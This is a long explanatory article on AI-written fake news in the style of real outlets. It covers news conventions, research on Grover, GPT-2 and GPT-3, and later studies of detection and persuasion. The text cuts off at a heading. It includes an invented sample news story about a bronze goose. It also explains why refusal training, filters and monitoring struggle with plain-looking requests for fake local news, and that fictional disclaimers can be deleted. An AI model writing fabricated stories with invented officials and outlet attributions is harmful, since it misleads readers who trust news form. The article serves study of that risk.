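# AI-Written Fake News in the Style of Real News Outlets

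## How news conventions signal reliability, and what a style request asks of a model

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece from the text before it. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write a news story on any subject within seconds, in the style of a news agency or a particular newspaper. The result is synthetic news, meaning text in news form that an AI model wrote entirely or mostly. Synthetic news may be true, but it becomes fake news when it reports events that did not happen and someone presents it as news.

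David Lazer and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2018 that fake news mimics the news media "in form but not in organizational process or intent", a definition Iona (2021) quotes in a library guide. The process is the reporting, editing and checking behind a story. Readers see only the form and have to infer the process from it.

### What each convention tells a reader

The headline, usually written by an editor, states what the outlet considers to be the news. It doesn't show who found the facts or where.

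A byline names the reporter, which makes a person answerable for the story. When Poynter (2003) asked editors about their byline policies, Bob Steele, who taught ethics at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, summed up the message of a byline as "Believe this information because my name is on it." The Statement of News Values and Principles of the Associated Press (2024), the American news agency known as AP, allows a byline on a story with a dateline only if the journalist was in the place named. It also requires a byline on every story that relies on anonymous sources.

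A dateline is the opening line that gives the place, and often the date and agency, from which the reporter filed. The news agency Reuters' *Standards & Values* allows a dateline only where the agency has staff or freelancers on the spot and is getting information from them, so the line amounts to a claim of presence. The editor of the Shelby Star, a small paper in North Carolina, told Poynter that its datelines gave the location of the story and not necessarily that of the reporter. He added that many readers would struggle to say what a dateline is. Twenty years later, research by the New York Times found that many readers took the dateline for the location of the news and did not know it meant a reporter was there, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times launches “enhanced bylines”* (2023). The paper dropped traditional datelines from its online stories and began to write "Reporting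 from Washington" instead.

The summary lead is a first sentence or paragraph that gives the outcome. The remaining facts run from most to least important, an order that journalists call the inverted pyramid. This order shows that someone ranked the facts, but not how anyone got them. Reporters did not always put the outcome first. William Howard Russell's 1854 dispatch on the Battle of Balaklava kept the charge of the Light Brigade for the end. Chip Scanlan, in a textbook excerpt published by Poynter (2003), traces the change to the telegraph, which at one early rate cost a penny a character, and to the young AP, which settled on brief, nonpartisan reports so that papers of any party could print them. Scanlan rejects the popular tale that Civil War reporters put the main facts first in case someone cut the wires, since researchers have found many chronological stories in the papers of the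 time. He prefers the historian David Mindich's argument, which others dispute, that the form began with the coverage of Lincoln's assassination. The morning after the shooting, many editors ran a telegram from Edwin Stanton, the secretary of war, on their front pages. If Mindich is right, one of the earliest examples of the form came from a government official, not a reporter.

Attribution, which identifies who supplied a fact or quotation, is more informative. AP tells its staff to attribute anything that someone could reasonably dispute, giving the source's full name and enough detail to explain why the person is credible. It does not accept "a source" alone as attribution. Reuters forbids its reporters to write "sources" when they have only one.

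A balancing quotation gives the other side's answer. AP requires "a real effort" to get a response from anyone whom a story shows in a negative light. An earlier version of its rules (Associated Press, 2006) also required the story to explain what the agency had tried if it could not reach the person. A sentence about an unanswered request for comment therefore indicates that somebody wrote or telephoned, and waited for a reply.

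An agency credit names the organisation that did the reporting when another outlet republishes it. The Reuters attribution guidelines require clients that run a Reuters text substantially unchanged to keep its dateline and byline. However, AP said in 2006 that it sometimes rewrote material from newspapers and broadcasters and sent it out without credit.

### Protection for the reporter

The conventions serve reporters as well as readers. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman (1972), in *A objectividade como ritual estratégico*, the Portuguese edition of her article "Objectivity as Strategic Ritual", described reporters who faced deadlines, the threat of libel suits and likely reprimands from their superiors, and who could not verify everything. In her example, a reporter who hedged every unverified fact would write that Robert Jones and his alleged wife gave what they described as a cocktail party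 at their supposed home. Reporters could instead follow procedures that they could later point to on the page.

Tuchman's main example is a senator who claims that the United States is falling behind the Soviet Union in some type of missile. The reporter cannot verify this before the paper goes to print, and may never be able to. But it is a fact that the senator said it, even if the claim is false. If the defence secretary then says the opposite, the reporter has another fact. By printing both, the reporter can claim to be objective, even though readers still don't know which claim is true. Tuchman found the same logic in how reporters add supporting detail, use quotation marks and follow the rule of putting the most important facts first. One reporter she observed sympathised with an anti-draft rally that his editors disliked. He included opinions he shared by quoting the speeches without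 naming the speakers, and the editors praised his work.

Tuchman called these procedures a ritual because they have little or only indirect bearing on their goal, and strategic because they ward off criticism. People outside the newsroom could also exploit them. News stories put an accusation above its denial because the accusation makes better news, and Tuchman cites an account of how skilfully Senator Joseph McCarthy used that rule.

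Her evidence comes largely from one metropolitan daily more than fifty years ago, and one of her cases complicates the argument. An editor who feared a libel suit held back a story about an unheated apartment building until his staff could quote more tenants. The ritual was meant to protect him, but it also added witnesses to the story because a reporter had to find tenants to quote, whereas a language model can write the quotations without finding anyone.

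### How readers judge what they cannot check

Few readers can check a report from a distant war or even from the next county. *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* describes how people evaluate claims using a psychological model called the content-source integration model. People can test a claim against what they already know (first-hand evaluation) or judge whether its source deserves trust (second-hand evaluation). They rely on the source when they don't know enough to test the claim themselves.

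Miriam Metzger and colleagues found that people use five rules of thumb to judge credibility online, according to *Virtual lab coats*: the reputation of the source, the endorsement of other people, consistency with other sources, whether the content violates expectations (by looking unprofessional, for instance), and whether somebody seems to have a hidden agenda. News form directly affects the last two, because readers expect a tidy lead and a measured tone from news, and neither suggests a hidden agenda. But reputation belongs to a particular outlet, so a fabricator can get it only by using that outlet's name.

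People describe their own fact-checking habits more favourably than researchers do. In *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News*, conducted in Italy, 63.5% of respondents said they judged a story true by looking for confirmation in other sources, and 61.4% by the reliability of the source. In the research that *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* reviews, however, students tended to judge a page by its appearance, domain name and logo, and adults who had the chance to search for confirmation rarely did. The two results come from different groups in different countries, so they do not strictly conflict, but observed behaviour is the better guide to the effect a convincing page can have.

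### A bronze goose in agency form

An invented event shows how much of a news story is form. Here is the plain claim: a bronze goose in the town of Pindle Marsh laid an egg. Neither the goose nor the town exists, and nor does the agency in this version:

> **Bronze goose lays egg in Pindle Marsh, council says**
>
> By Odile Farrant
>
> PINDLE MARSH, March 3 (Halfmoon News Agency) – A bronze goose in the market square laid an egg weighing 2.3 kilograms on Tuesday, the town council said.
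>
> The council voted to fence off the statue, according to the minutes of an emergency meeting. "We are treating it as a traffic matter," said Bertram Quill, the town clerk.
>
> Experts described the event as unusual. The foundry that cast the goose did not respond to a request for comment.

Added words count as evidence here if they point to a person or record outside the text that a reader could check to see whether the story is false. Other added words only suggest that someone did some reporting.

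| Added words | Evidence or suggestion? |
|---|---|
| "the town council said" | Evidence: a reader can ask the council |
| "according to the minutes of an emergency meeting" | Evidence: the minutes exist or they do not |
| "said Bertram Quill, the town clerk" | Evidence: a named official can deny the quotation |
| "(Halfmoon News Agency)" | Evidence: a reader can look for the story at the agency itself |
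| "By Odile Farrant" | Mostly suggestion: a reader can look her up, but her existence would prove nothing about the goose |
| "PINDLE MARSH, March 3" | Suggestion that a reporter was there |
| "2.3 kilograms" | Suggestion that somebody weighed the egg |
| "Experts described the event as unusual" | Suggestion: there is nobody to ask |
| "did not respond to a request for comment" | Suggestion that somebody made a request |

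The evidence is useful only if a reader checks it, and for this story every check fails. Quill and the unnamed experts seem equally credible to a reader who doesn't check.

Vague attribution may still be a useful warning sign. Jære's *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible* describes research by the linguist Silje Susanne Alvestad, who found that AI-written propaganda relied heavily on phrases such as "according to researchers", which give readers no named source to check. American readers nonetheless rated AI-written disinformation as more credible than disinformation written by humans. A story without vague phrases isn't necessarily reliable, though, since a model can invent a town clerk as easily as an unnamed expert.

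### Register, house style and impersonation

A person who wants the goose story from a model might ask only for news register, the general manner of news reporting, by requesting "a short news report." This register isn't specific to any outlet. For example, newspapers, AP and Reuters all use the summary lead (Poynter, 2007).

House style is narrower, consisting of the written rules and habits that make one outlet's copy recognisable. SJSU's *AP Style* (2024), a university handout, explains that many American publications start from AP's stylebook and add their own variations. The rules can be very detailed. Reuters' general style guide had 2,213 entries when the agency put its whole handbook online, according to The Baron's *Reuters' complete Handbook of Journalism goes online* (2009). Anyone may read the handbook and follow it, and a trainee who does so is not pretending to be Reuters.

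Outlet impersonation means presenting a text as the work of a real outlet by using its name, logo, web address or a reporter's byline. This lets an impersonator exploit the outlet's reputation, which register and house style cannot supply on their own. Reuters bars its journalists from posing as staff of other news organisations.

Wire copy, meaning reports that agencies write for other outlets to republish, blurs the distinction between imitating an outlet's style and claiming it as the source, though the two are separate in principle. The dateline normally includes the agency's name, so a faithful imitation of a Reuters story will tend to have the word "Reuters" in its first line. A user who wanted only the style then has a text attributed to Reuters. People disagree about whether a model should decline to imitate a named outlet at all.

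Researchers do not always keep these requests apart either. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), a test set for fake news detectors, includes a style imitation category. The researchers gave a model the web address of an existing article and told it to write a new one in the same style. They supplied no topic or claim, so the model took both its style and its story material from that article. They chose articles from established outlets to keep the writing professional, so the category represents professional news style in general more than any one outlet's style.

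### How a model imitates, and how it learns to refuse

A developer trains a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it news. At each point the model estimates what comes next, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next piece of text more probable. A summary lead usually follows a place name in capitals, a date and an agency in brackets, with an attribution soon after. The model learns to predict this pattern without anyone writing down the rule. A style request changes the context, so when a user asks for agency copy, agency copy becomes the likely continuation. The model produces the quotation from Bertram Quill in the same way, because a quotation from a named official fits at that point.

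Text that fits its context can still be false. Developers train models further to be accurate, and many models can search the web, so they are often right about well-documented matters. But even with both, a model can't do first-hand reporting in Pindle Marsh.

Models also learn through training to refuse requests, in whole or in part. Developers give the model harmful and harmless requests, and people, or other models following written rules, grade the answers. Further training makes the better-graded kind of answer more likely, which for a harmful request means one that declines or offers something safer. The model learns a tendency to refuse, not a list of banned topics, and that tendency depends on how closely a new request resembles the harmful ones in training. Developers add other safeguards, such as filters that classify requests and outputs, and monitoring of accounts. With an open-weight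 model, however, anyone can download the parameters and alter them, and the developer has no account to monitor.

All of these measures depend on detecting some sign of a problem. The goose story is easy to recognize as false because statues don't lay eggs. If the story were instead about a burst water main that had closed a school, the request would look exactly like one from a council press officer with a true announcement to write up. A novelist or a teacher might send the same words, and so might someone who wants to keep parents away from the school. The model could search for the event, but finding nothing would prove little about a pipe that broke an hour ago. Some requests are easier to spot, for instance because they contradict well-known facts, accuse a real person of a crime or ask for a real reporter's byline. Requests for a plain news story on an ordinary local subject contain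 the fewest signs for a safeguard to detect.

The finished text doesn't settle whether a story is true, either. Jære also describes research at the University of Birmingham that compared the true and false stories of Jayson Blair, the New York Times reporter who lost his job in 2003 for fabrication. Blair mostly used the present tense for his inventions and the past tense for his real reporting. But when Alvestad's group compared different writers and languages, they concluded that fake news has no universal language.

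A model can also compromise by writing the story and adding a notice that it is fictional, but the notice is ordinary text that the user can delete. *Many Ways to Be Fake* routinely deleted such notices when preparing its test articles.

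## Grover, GPT-2 and GPT-3: the first tests of machine-written news on readers

Researchers began testing news written by large language models on readers in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. The models of that time were weak by present standards, and some of their stories stopped making sense after a few paragraphs. Most of these experiments measured something other than whether readers can recognise AI-written news, though people still cite them as proof that readers can't.

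Detection means telling whether a machine or a person wrote a text. Credibility means readers find the text believable or trustworthy, and persuasion means they come to agree with its claims. A reader can recognize a story as AI-written and still believe it, since a model can write up true events, or may take it for human work and distrust it. Someone can also find a report credible without changing their mind about the policy it concerns.

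### Grover: the outlet as an input

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built a model called Grover to study how somebody might mass-produce fake news, before anyone did so. Most language models then treated a document as a single run of text. Grover treated a news article as five fields, and modelled how likely they were to occur together:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

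The domain is the outlet's web address. A user could fill in some of the fields and have Grover write the others. Each field had its own opening and closing markers. To generate the body of an article, the software added the body's opening marker and let the model write until it produced the closing one. During training, the researchers varied which fields came first and sometimes left fields out, so the model learned to work from incomplete information.

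Users could get an article in the style of the New York Times by entering the paper's address in Grover's domain field, without describing the style or supplying a sample. In the researchers' example, a user enters a domain, a date and an anti-vaccine headline. Grover writes the body, then invents a byline, and finally replaces the headline with a more realistic one. This design made it hard to separate imitating an outlet's style from impersonating the outlet, because the only way to request the Times's style was to label the article as the Times's own.

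Grover learned from 120 gigabytes of articles from the 5,000 news sites that Google News indexed. The largest version, Grover-Mega, had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released the same year. Training it took two weeks and cost about $25,000. The researchers tested Grover on articles from April 2019, which were not in its training data. Supplying an article's outlet, date, authors and headline lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next piece of text, by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and the largest version reached 8.7. That reduction is for all four fields together, so it doesn't show how much the outlet alone helped.

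### How credible readers found the stories

Zellers and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to score four kinds of article: news from reputable sites, Grover's articles based on the same domains and headlines, propaganda from known propaganda sites, and Grover's versions of that propaganda. There were 100 articles of each kind, and three people scored each one from 1 to 3 on style, whether the content made sense, and overall trustworthiness.

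Real news scored higher than Grover's imitation of it, but Grover's versions of propaganda articles averaged 2.42 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the human-written ones. This difference was statistically significant.

This gain was in raters' judgments of whether an article "read like it comes from a trustworthy source", a question the researchers acknowledged emphasizes style. Grover had learned from thousands of news sites, so it probably gave the propaganda a more professional news register than its original writers had. The researchers also considered whether Grover had ignored the headline and written something blander. Raters scored the human-written propaganda 2.85 out of 3 for consistency with its headline and Grover's versions 2.64, so Grover was slightly less consistent but mostly kept to the subject.

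Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, ran three experiments with GPT-2, also on Mechanical Turk. They compared versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI, where Brundage worked, gave them early access to the model.

*All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* started from a real New York Times report of May 2019, in which North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations protested at the American seizure of a cargo ship. GPT-2 received the first one or two sentences and wrote the rest, so every AI version opened with the Times's real dateline and lead. About 500 people took part for each size of model, and each read one text. The texts, reprinted in the paper's appendix, include phrases that reporters use when they have contacted sources, although nobody had contacted any. One version said a Justice Department spokeswoman "did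 not respond to a request for comment", and another cited a diplomat "not authorized to speak publicly".

The researchers picked the most convincing outputs by hand, to imitate a propagandist with good English and some time to spare. They meant to exclude stories with obvious errors. The appendix gives as an example a sentence claiming that "DPRK" stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father, but the same sentence appears in one of the texts listed as shown to readers.

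Another experiment replaced hand selection with a short program that removed advertisements and newsletter invitations from GPT-2's output. About 200 people per model size each read a different story. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, quote the mean scores on the study's credibility index as 6.65 for the smallest model, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.93 for the largest. Those averages suggest that size made little difference. The appendix compares the full distribution of scores and finds that the smallest model differed sharply from both of the others, while the two larger ones were statistically indistinguishable. The two accounts are hard to reconcile for the smallest model, but both show little or no gain from doubling the size from 774 million parameters.

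The largest of the three experiments, with 1,506 people, was about partisanship. It used reports about a caravan of Central American migrants from HuffPost, the AP and Fox News, representing the left, centre and right. For each outlet, readers saw either the original, a GPT-2 version that began with the original's first sentence, or the GPT-2 version under a warning that it might be false or AI-generated. Two people had ranked 20 outputs to find the best, but the version based on the AP report still ended with a meeting held by the president of Ukraine. That version also named the AP as its source twice, in a dateline reading "TIJUANA, Mexico (AP)" and in a quote from an officer who "told The Associated Press" about the migrants.

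Democrats were generally less likely than Republicans to find the stories credible, and the warning reduced their trust more. People with degrees and people who read news online every day were also more sceptical. The stories did not change readers' views on policy. Republicans favoured a wall on the Mexican border and Democrats opposed it, whatever they had read.

### Two conclusions about a question nobody asked

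Zellers and colleagues reported their ratings under the heading "Humans are Easily Fooled by Grover-written Propaganda". Kreps and colleagues concluded that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" AI text from human text. Both statements seem to be about detection, but the evidence behind them is about credibility.

Grover's raters scored style, content and trustworthiness. The appendix by Kreps and colleagues prints the full questionnaires for the North Korea and caravan experiments, and neither includes a question about who or what wrote the story. Readers said how credible the story was, whether they would share it and what they thought about the issue. Readers who give two stories similar credibility scores may still have a good idea which one a machine wrote, or may never have thought about it.

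A later test shows that the distinction between trusting an article and recognizing it as machine-written matters in practice. *Show, Write, and Retrieve* (2021) tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could tell human-written articles from machine-written ones, and they were right 76.4% of the time for articles by Grover-Mega. The result doesn't overturn the trust ratings, because the articles and readers were different. But it is well above the 50% expected from guessing, which counts against the claim that Grover-Mega easily fooled people.

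### Telling machine from human

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters, it also tested whether readers could tell machine-written news from human-written news. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com. They showed models of different sizes three earlier news articles as examples of the form, then had each model write an article of about 200 words for each headline. About 80 Americans per model read a mixture of real and generated articles and rated each one from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", or answered that they didn't know. Accuracy was the share of correct answers, excluding the "don't know" responses.

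The researchers included a deliberately bad model to check that people were paying attention, and participants judged that test correctly 86% of the time. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest GPT-3 and 52% for the largest, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 54%, so people did no better than chance on the largest model. They spent longer on text from larger models but were no more accurate.

The team repeated the test with 12 Reuters world news reports and GPT-3 versions of about 500 words, because earlier research had suggested that longer texts are easier to detect. Accuracy was again 52%.

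The article that misled the most people reported a split in the United Methodist Church over gay marriage. Only 12% of those who gave a verdict identified it as machine-written. GPT-3 had a real headline but no reporting on the story, and it attributed its details to the Washington Post, which it named three times. The easiest article to identify was a muddled item about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and his dinner jacket, which readers judged with only 61% accuracy.

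This is much better evidence about detection than the GPT-2 studies, but it doesn't show whether anybody believed the stories. Most of the headlines were ordinary news, and a reader who thought a person wrote the Methodist article may have believed it, doubted it or not cared whether it was true.

Software was better than people at spotting machine-written news in these years, at least under favourable conditions. Zellers and colleagues trained Grover as a detector on 5,000 of its own articles and 5,000 written by people, and it classified 92% of new articles correctly. For the best detector built on another model, accuracy was 73% according to the paper's abstract, and 70.1% against the largest Grover in the detailed results.

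Grover was good at detecting its own text because of how it chose words. The researchers limited each word to the most likely candidates, up to a combined probability of 96%. This avoids bizarre choices, but people use an unlikely word now and then. If *p* is the share of probability the software keeps and *n* is the number of words, the chance that a person writes a text without using any word outside the permitted range is about *p*ⁿ. For 100 words at 96%, that is less than 2%. A long text without any unlikely words is therefore suspicious, and a detector can best notice their absence if its word probabilities are nearly the same as those of the model that wrote the text.

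The detector did little better than chance when it had no more than 256 articles from the model it was meant to detect and no other machine-written text to learn from. It also judged only whether a machine wrote the articles, not whether they were true. Some outlets in the training data already used software to write accurate financial reports from templates, and a perfect detector would flag those reports too.

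### Coming to agree with propaganda

For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They used six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. GPT-3 wrote three new versions on each topic, based on a sentence or two from the original and three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style.

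The researchers summed up each original article in one claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Every participant read articles on two of the topics and gave an opinion on the claims for all six topics. Their answers on the four topics they had not read about served as the baseline.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
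|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all outputs | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that actually made the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each topic, from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

Reading one GPT-3 article raised agreement with its claim by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for an original article. The gap came from a few weak outputs, two of which did not make the claim. After a person removed those two, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

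The last row needs more caution because the "best" articles are the ones that persuaded the most people in the survey, which a propagandist would not know when choosing what to publish. Taking the highest of three noisy results also inflates GPT-3's average, while each original had only one result. The fairer finding is that GPT-3, with a little human help, roughly matched the originals.

The original articles were an easy standard to match. Only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy and 52.4% thought them well written, and GPT-3 scored at least as well on both. More people agreed with the claims in the originals than trusted the articles, partly because about a quarter would have agreed anyway. Averages can't show whether the same people distrusted an article and accepted its point, but they do show that a credibility score is a poor measure of persuasion.

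The result seems to contradict Kreps and colleagues, who found that AI-written news barely changed policy views. Most of the difference comes from the questions. Both teams asked about the border wall, but Kreps and colleagues asked whether the United States should build more of it, and most Americans had firm opinions on that by 2019. Goldstein and colleagues asked whether Saudi Arabia had promised to pay for it, and few people can have had a view on that before reading the article. Fabricated stories can persuade most when readers know nothing about the subject. Goldstein and colleagues also measured agreement in the same survey that presented the article, so the study doesn't establish how long the effect lasts.

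### What newer studies add

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 are years out of date, so the scores from these experiments can't be used as estimates for the models of 2026. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 address the same questions, although none repeats the early designs exactly.

Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, tested detection with 13 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Their 2,340 participants read material for an invented British disinformation campaign, with false claims about voting arrangements and members of parliament. For almost all models released since 2022, participants failed to recognise the AI text more than half the time. They judged text from two models to be human-written more often than they did text that people wrote. The material included social media profiles, posts and replies as well as news articles,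 so the results are not about news alone.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) avoided the confusion in the earlier research by having readers rate each piece of news on two separate sliders, one for whether a human or a machine had written it and one for whether it was legitimate or fake. The study used six models, none newer than GPT-4o, and found no significant difference between the scores for human and machine text.

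The paper's answer to its title question is an unqualified no, which the data can't support. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so if judgments followed the same proportions, fewer than 50 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human writing. With so few, the comparison could easily miss a real difference. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, because 1,054 people who each judged at least five texts would have produced more than 5,000 judgments, not 2,318.

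Other work suggests that the ability to detect AI text depends on the reader. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of detection tests, found that people performed close to chance in most of them. In one test, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. However, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title partly on tests with news articles, including an AI version of an AP story about a pilot who drops Thanksgiving turkeys to remote homes in Alaska. The participants in 2020 could not have had such practice with AI text because hardly anyone had used a language model.

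Stefkovics and Gere (2026) ran the largest study of credibility, *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*. They showed 27,000 people in 27 European countries short headlines about the war in Ukraine. Half were true and half false, with human and AI versions of each kind. On a four-point scale of how real they seemed, true headlines averaged 2.60 and false ones 2.15, while AI headlines averaged 2.40 and human ones 2.34. People could therefore tell true from false to some extent, but whether AI had written a headline made almost no difference to their ratings. Even so, 34% of the ratings for false headlines were "mostly" or "completely real". Headlines also give an invented story little room for datelines, quotations and the other conventions of a full report.

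Training in journalism may not help much with those conventions. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, journalism students in China and Vietnam rated AI-written articles higher than human-written ones for readability and for how well the headline fit. Their ratings for factual accuracy and use of sources did not differ significantly.

The early findings on persuasion need updating most. Goldstein and colleagues expected newer models to persuade readers at least as well as GPT-3. In a policy brief on their study, Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, called for experiments to test this. One later survey used articles from DCWeekly, a real propaganda site that had begun using AI.

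## Experiments on which features make a false story believable

Most of the experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3 compared machine-written stories with human-written ones, so they don't show which features readers were responding to. A news story combines a claim with a tone, some quoted sources and usually the name of an outlet, and any of these might make it believable. To separate their effects, researchers need versions of the same story that differ in only one feature. Some newer studies come close to this for quotations and headlines, but not for datelines or house style.

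### A competition to write fake news

In spring 2024 Pennsylvania State University invited its students and staff to write fake news with chatbots. Over four weeks 110 participants produced 252 stories, most with ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and explained why each was false. The best three won prizes of up to $500. In *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues analysed the entries. They presented the paper at NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference.

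In the second round, 84 other people each read nine fake and nine real stories and labelled them without looking anything up. The real stories came from outlets such as the New York Times and CNN. The organisers picked unusual ones so that readers would not already know them.

Readers correctly labelled about 60% of the fakes, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did no better. On the real stories, GPT-4o gave 68% more correct answers than people did. Its score can't exceed 100%, so people recognised at most about 60% of the real stories. The researchers attribute the model's lead to its training on recent web data. If they are right, that data may have covered the events in the stories, which makes the model's score a poor measure of how convincing the writing was.

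The figure for fakes probably overstates the readers' ability to tell fake stories from real ones. They knew that some of the stories were fake and leaned towards that answer, and a reader who labelled every story fake would have caught all the fakes.

Pictures made no consistent difference. Most readers recognized 9 of the 12 fake stories with an AI-made picture as fake, and 33 of the 51 with an authentic one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the AI-made pictures helped readers recognize the fakes, but a difference that depends on 12 stories could easily be chance. The design was also flawed because every real story had a picture and only a quarter of the fake ones did, so an observant reader could have treated a missing picture as a clue.

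The participants also described how they made their stories more credible. Nearly half started from a false statement and had the model build a story around it. About a quarter asked for a particular style, and a fifth added invented citations or quotations, often from well-known people or reputable publications. Many combined several approaches.

Neither requesting a style nor inventing authorities made stories clearly more believable. Among stories without pictures, readers caught 65% of those with a requested style and 63% of those with invented authorities, compared with 68% of those that began with a simple instruction. These groups overlap, and the participants chose their own methods, so the figures can't isolate the effect of any one method. Stories that people had revised by hand fooled readers most often, but there were only about 13 of them.

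### What a warning does to readers

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025, *International Journal of Communication*) tested how warnings about AI affect readers. In November 2023, the study showed 897 Canadian adults eight news items, each with a headline and a picture. Four were genuine and four were false items made with AI. One group first watched a two-minute video about using AI for political disinformation, a second watched one about AI art, and a third watched nothing. Participants then said whether each event had happened.

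The researchers measured how well people told the two kinds apart with an index from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of genuine items that a person accepts as genuine, and F is the share of fake items that the person accepts. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who accepts both kinds equally often scores 0. The average score was 0.15. Someone with that score and no leaning toward either answer would be right about 53% of the time. The average was low partly because the researchers had used a pre-test to avoid items that were too obvious.

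Neither video improved the score. People who had watched the disinformation video called more items false, both genuine and fake, than people who had watched no video. The study varied the warning and not the news items, so it doesn't show which features make a story believable. But it does show why tests of such features need to include true stories, since without them researchers can't tell whether a feature helps readers spot fakes or only makes them doubt everything.

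### The claim, and what readers already know

Urbaniak, Grodzki and Phillips set out to test persuasive features directly in *Gen Z and the crisis of trust* (2025). They showed 47 students in Poznań, Poland, eight video news items, four true and four false, read by an AI-generated presenter. The paper's title refers to AI-generated fake news, but the researchers describe fabricating the false stories themselves. They filled these stories with "credibility factors" such as names, dates, figures and institutions, which they expected would lead more students to believe them.

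About a quarter of the students thought life expectancy in Africa might have fallen, when it had risen by nearly ten years. That story cited two researchers at an invented university in Uganda. Another story said Italy would rebuild the Colosseum with glass and steel. It named an architect and gave a cost of 173 million euros, but only about a tenth thought it might be true. Just 6% believed that depression was declining among young people, though the story cited statistics and researchers. The students' university had recently publicised a mental health programme, so they had reason to doubt the claim.

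The students were also sceptical of true news. Only 17% accepted an accurate report that sewage had closed beaches in England and Wales.

Every false story contained credibility factors, and the researchers did not test versions without them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the factors made the stories more believable, and Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definitive answer. The differences between the stories do suggest that added detail has little effect on readers who know the subject.

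The Penn State results on local news fit that explanation. Readers from the university caught 16 of the 24 fake local stories that had no picture. GPT-4o caught only 7, which the researchers attribute to thin coverage of local events in its training data.

Belief also depends on which false claim a story makes. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about COVID-19, ten written by GPT-4 and ten by people. Participants did not know that all 20 were false. On average, they rated the AI statements about 20% lower for accuracy and accepted them as true 36.3% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the human ones. Yet they were willing to share about 12% of each kind.

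However, the two sets contained different claims. One of the human statements was that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency had proposed martial law, while one of GPT-4's was that the virus spread only in cold or dry places. The researchers took the human statements from fact-checking websites and an earlier study, so many had probably already spread widely. GPT-4's statements had not been selected this way. The experiment therefore compares two sets of falsehoods more than two writers. The statements were also single lines, not news reports.

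### Quotations, tone and clickbait

A trust experiment in Spain and the UK tested individual features of the text more closely. Song, Santos Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, designed it with journalists and fact-checkers in both countries. In June 2023, 1,601 people each read three short texts, one on each of these false claims:

- electric cars emit harmful radiation
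- the British government changed its citizen registry after the Cambridge Dictionary redefined "man" and "woman"
- the COVID-19 vaccine created a new blood type

Each text had a headline and two paragraphs, on a plain background that did not resemble any outlet's design. For each claim, people and ChatGPT each wrote eight versions, which differed in tone, headline and sources. Readers rated their trust on a scale from 1 to either 7 or 8 (the paper gives both figures).

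| Feature | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Expert quotations or data added to a neutral text | +0.26 |
| Clickbait headline | −0.46 |
| Phrase attacking a group of people, in a human-written text | −0.30 |
| Arguing for the electric car claim instead of staying neutral, in a human-written text | −0.56 |
| Arguing against the electric car claim instead of staying neutral, in a human-written text | +0.66 |

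The quotation result is the most relevant to attribution, but it was barely statistically significant. The added material could be expert quotations or data, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of quotations alone. The clickbait result is stronger evidence and suggests that a sober headline makes a false story more believable.

The results for tone are harder to interpret. The researchers wanted the neutral texts to resemble agency reports, and on electric cars readers trusted these more than texts that argued for the false claim. But the neutral headline said that the European Union was investigating whether electric cars emit harmful radiation, while the headline supporting the claim said that they do. Readers may have trusted the neutral version because it claimed less, which is also how Tuchman's reporters protected themselves. Readers also had good reason to trust the texts that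 argued against the claim more, because these were closer to the truth, although the paper describes all the texts as fake news.

Song and colleagues conclude that readers trusted AI and human writers about equally. But in their analysis of clickbait and abusive language, ChatGPT's texts scored 0.35 points higher than human ones when they contained no abuse.

In an older experiment, reported in *Effect of source attribution on perception of online news stories*, 48 people read three online stories with quotations and three without. They rated stories with quotations as more credible than identical stories without them. This supports the Spanish and British result, but the experiment concerned online news in general, not fabricated stories, and didn't compare a named official with vague phrases such as "experts said".

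### The outlet's name and the dateline

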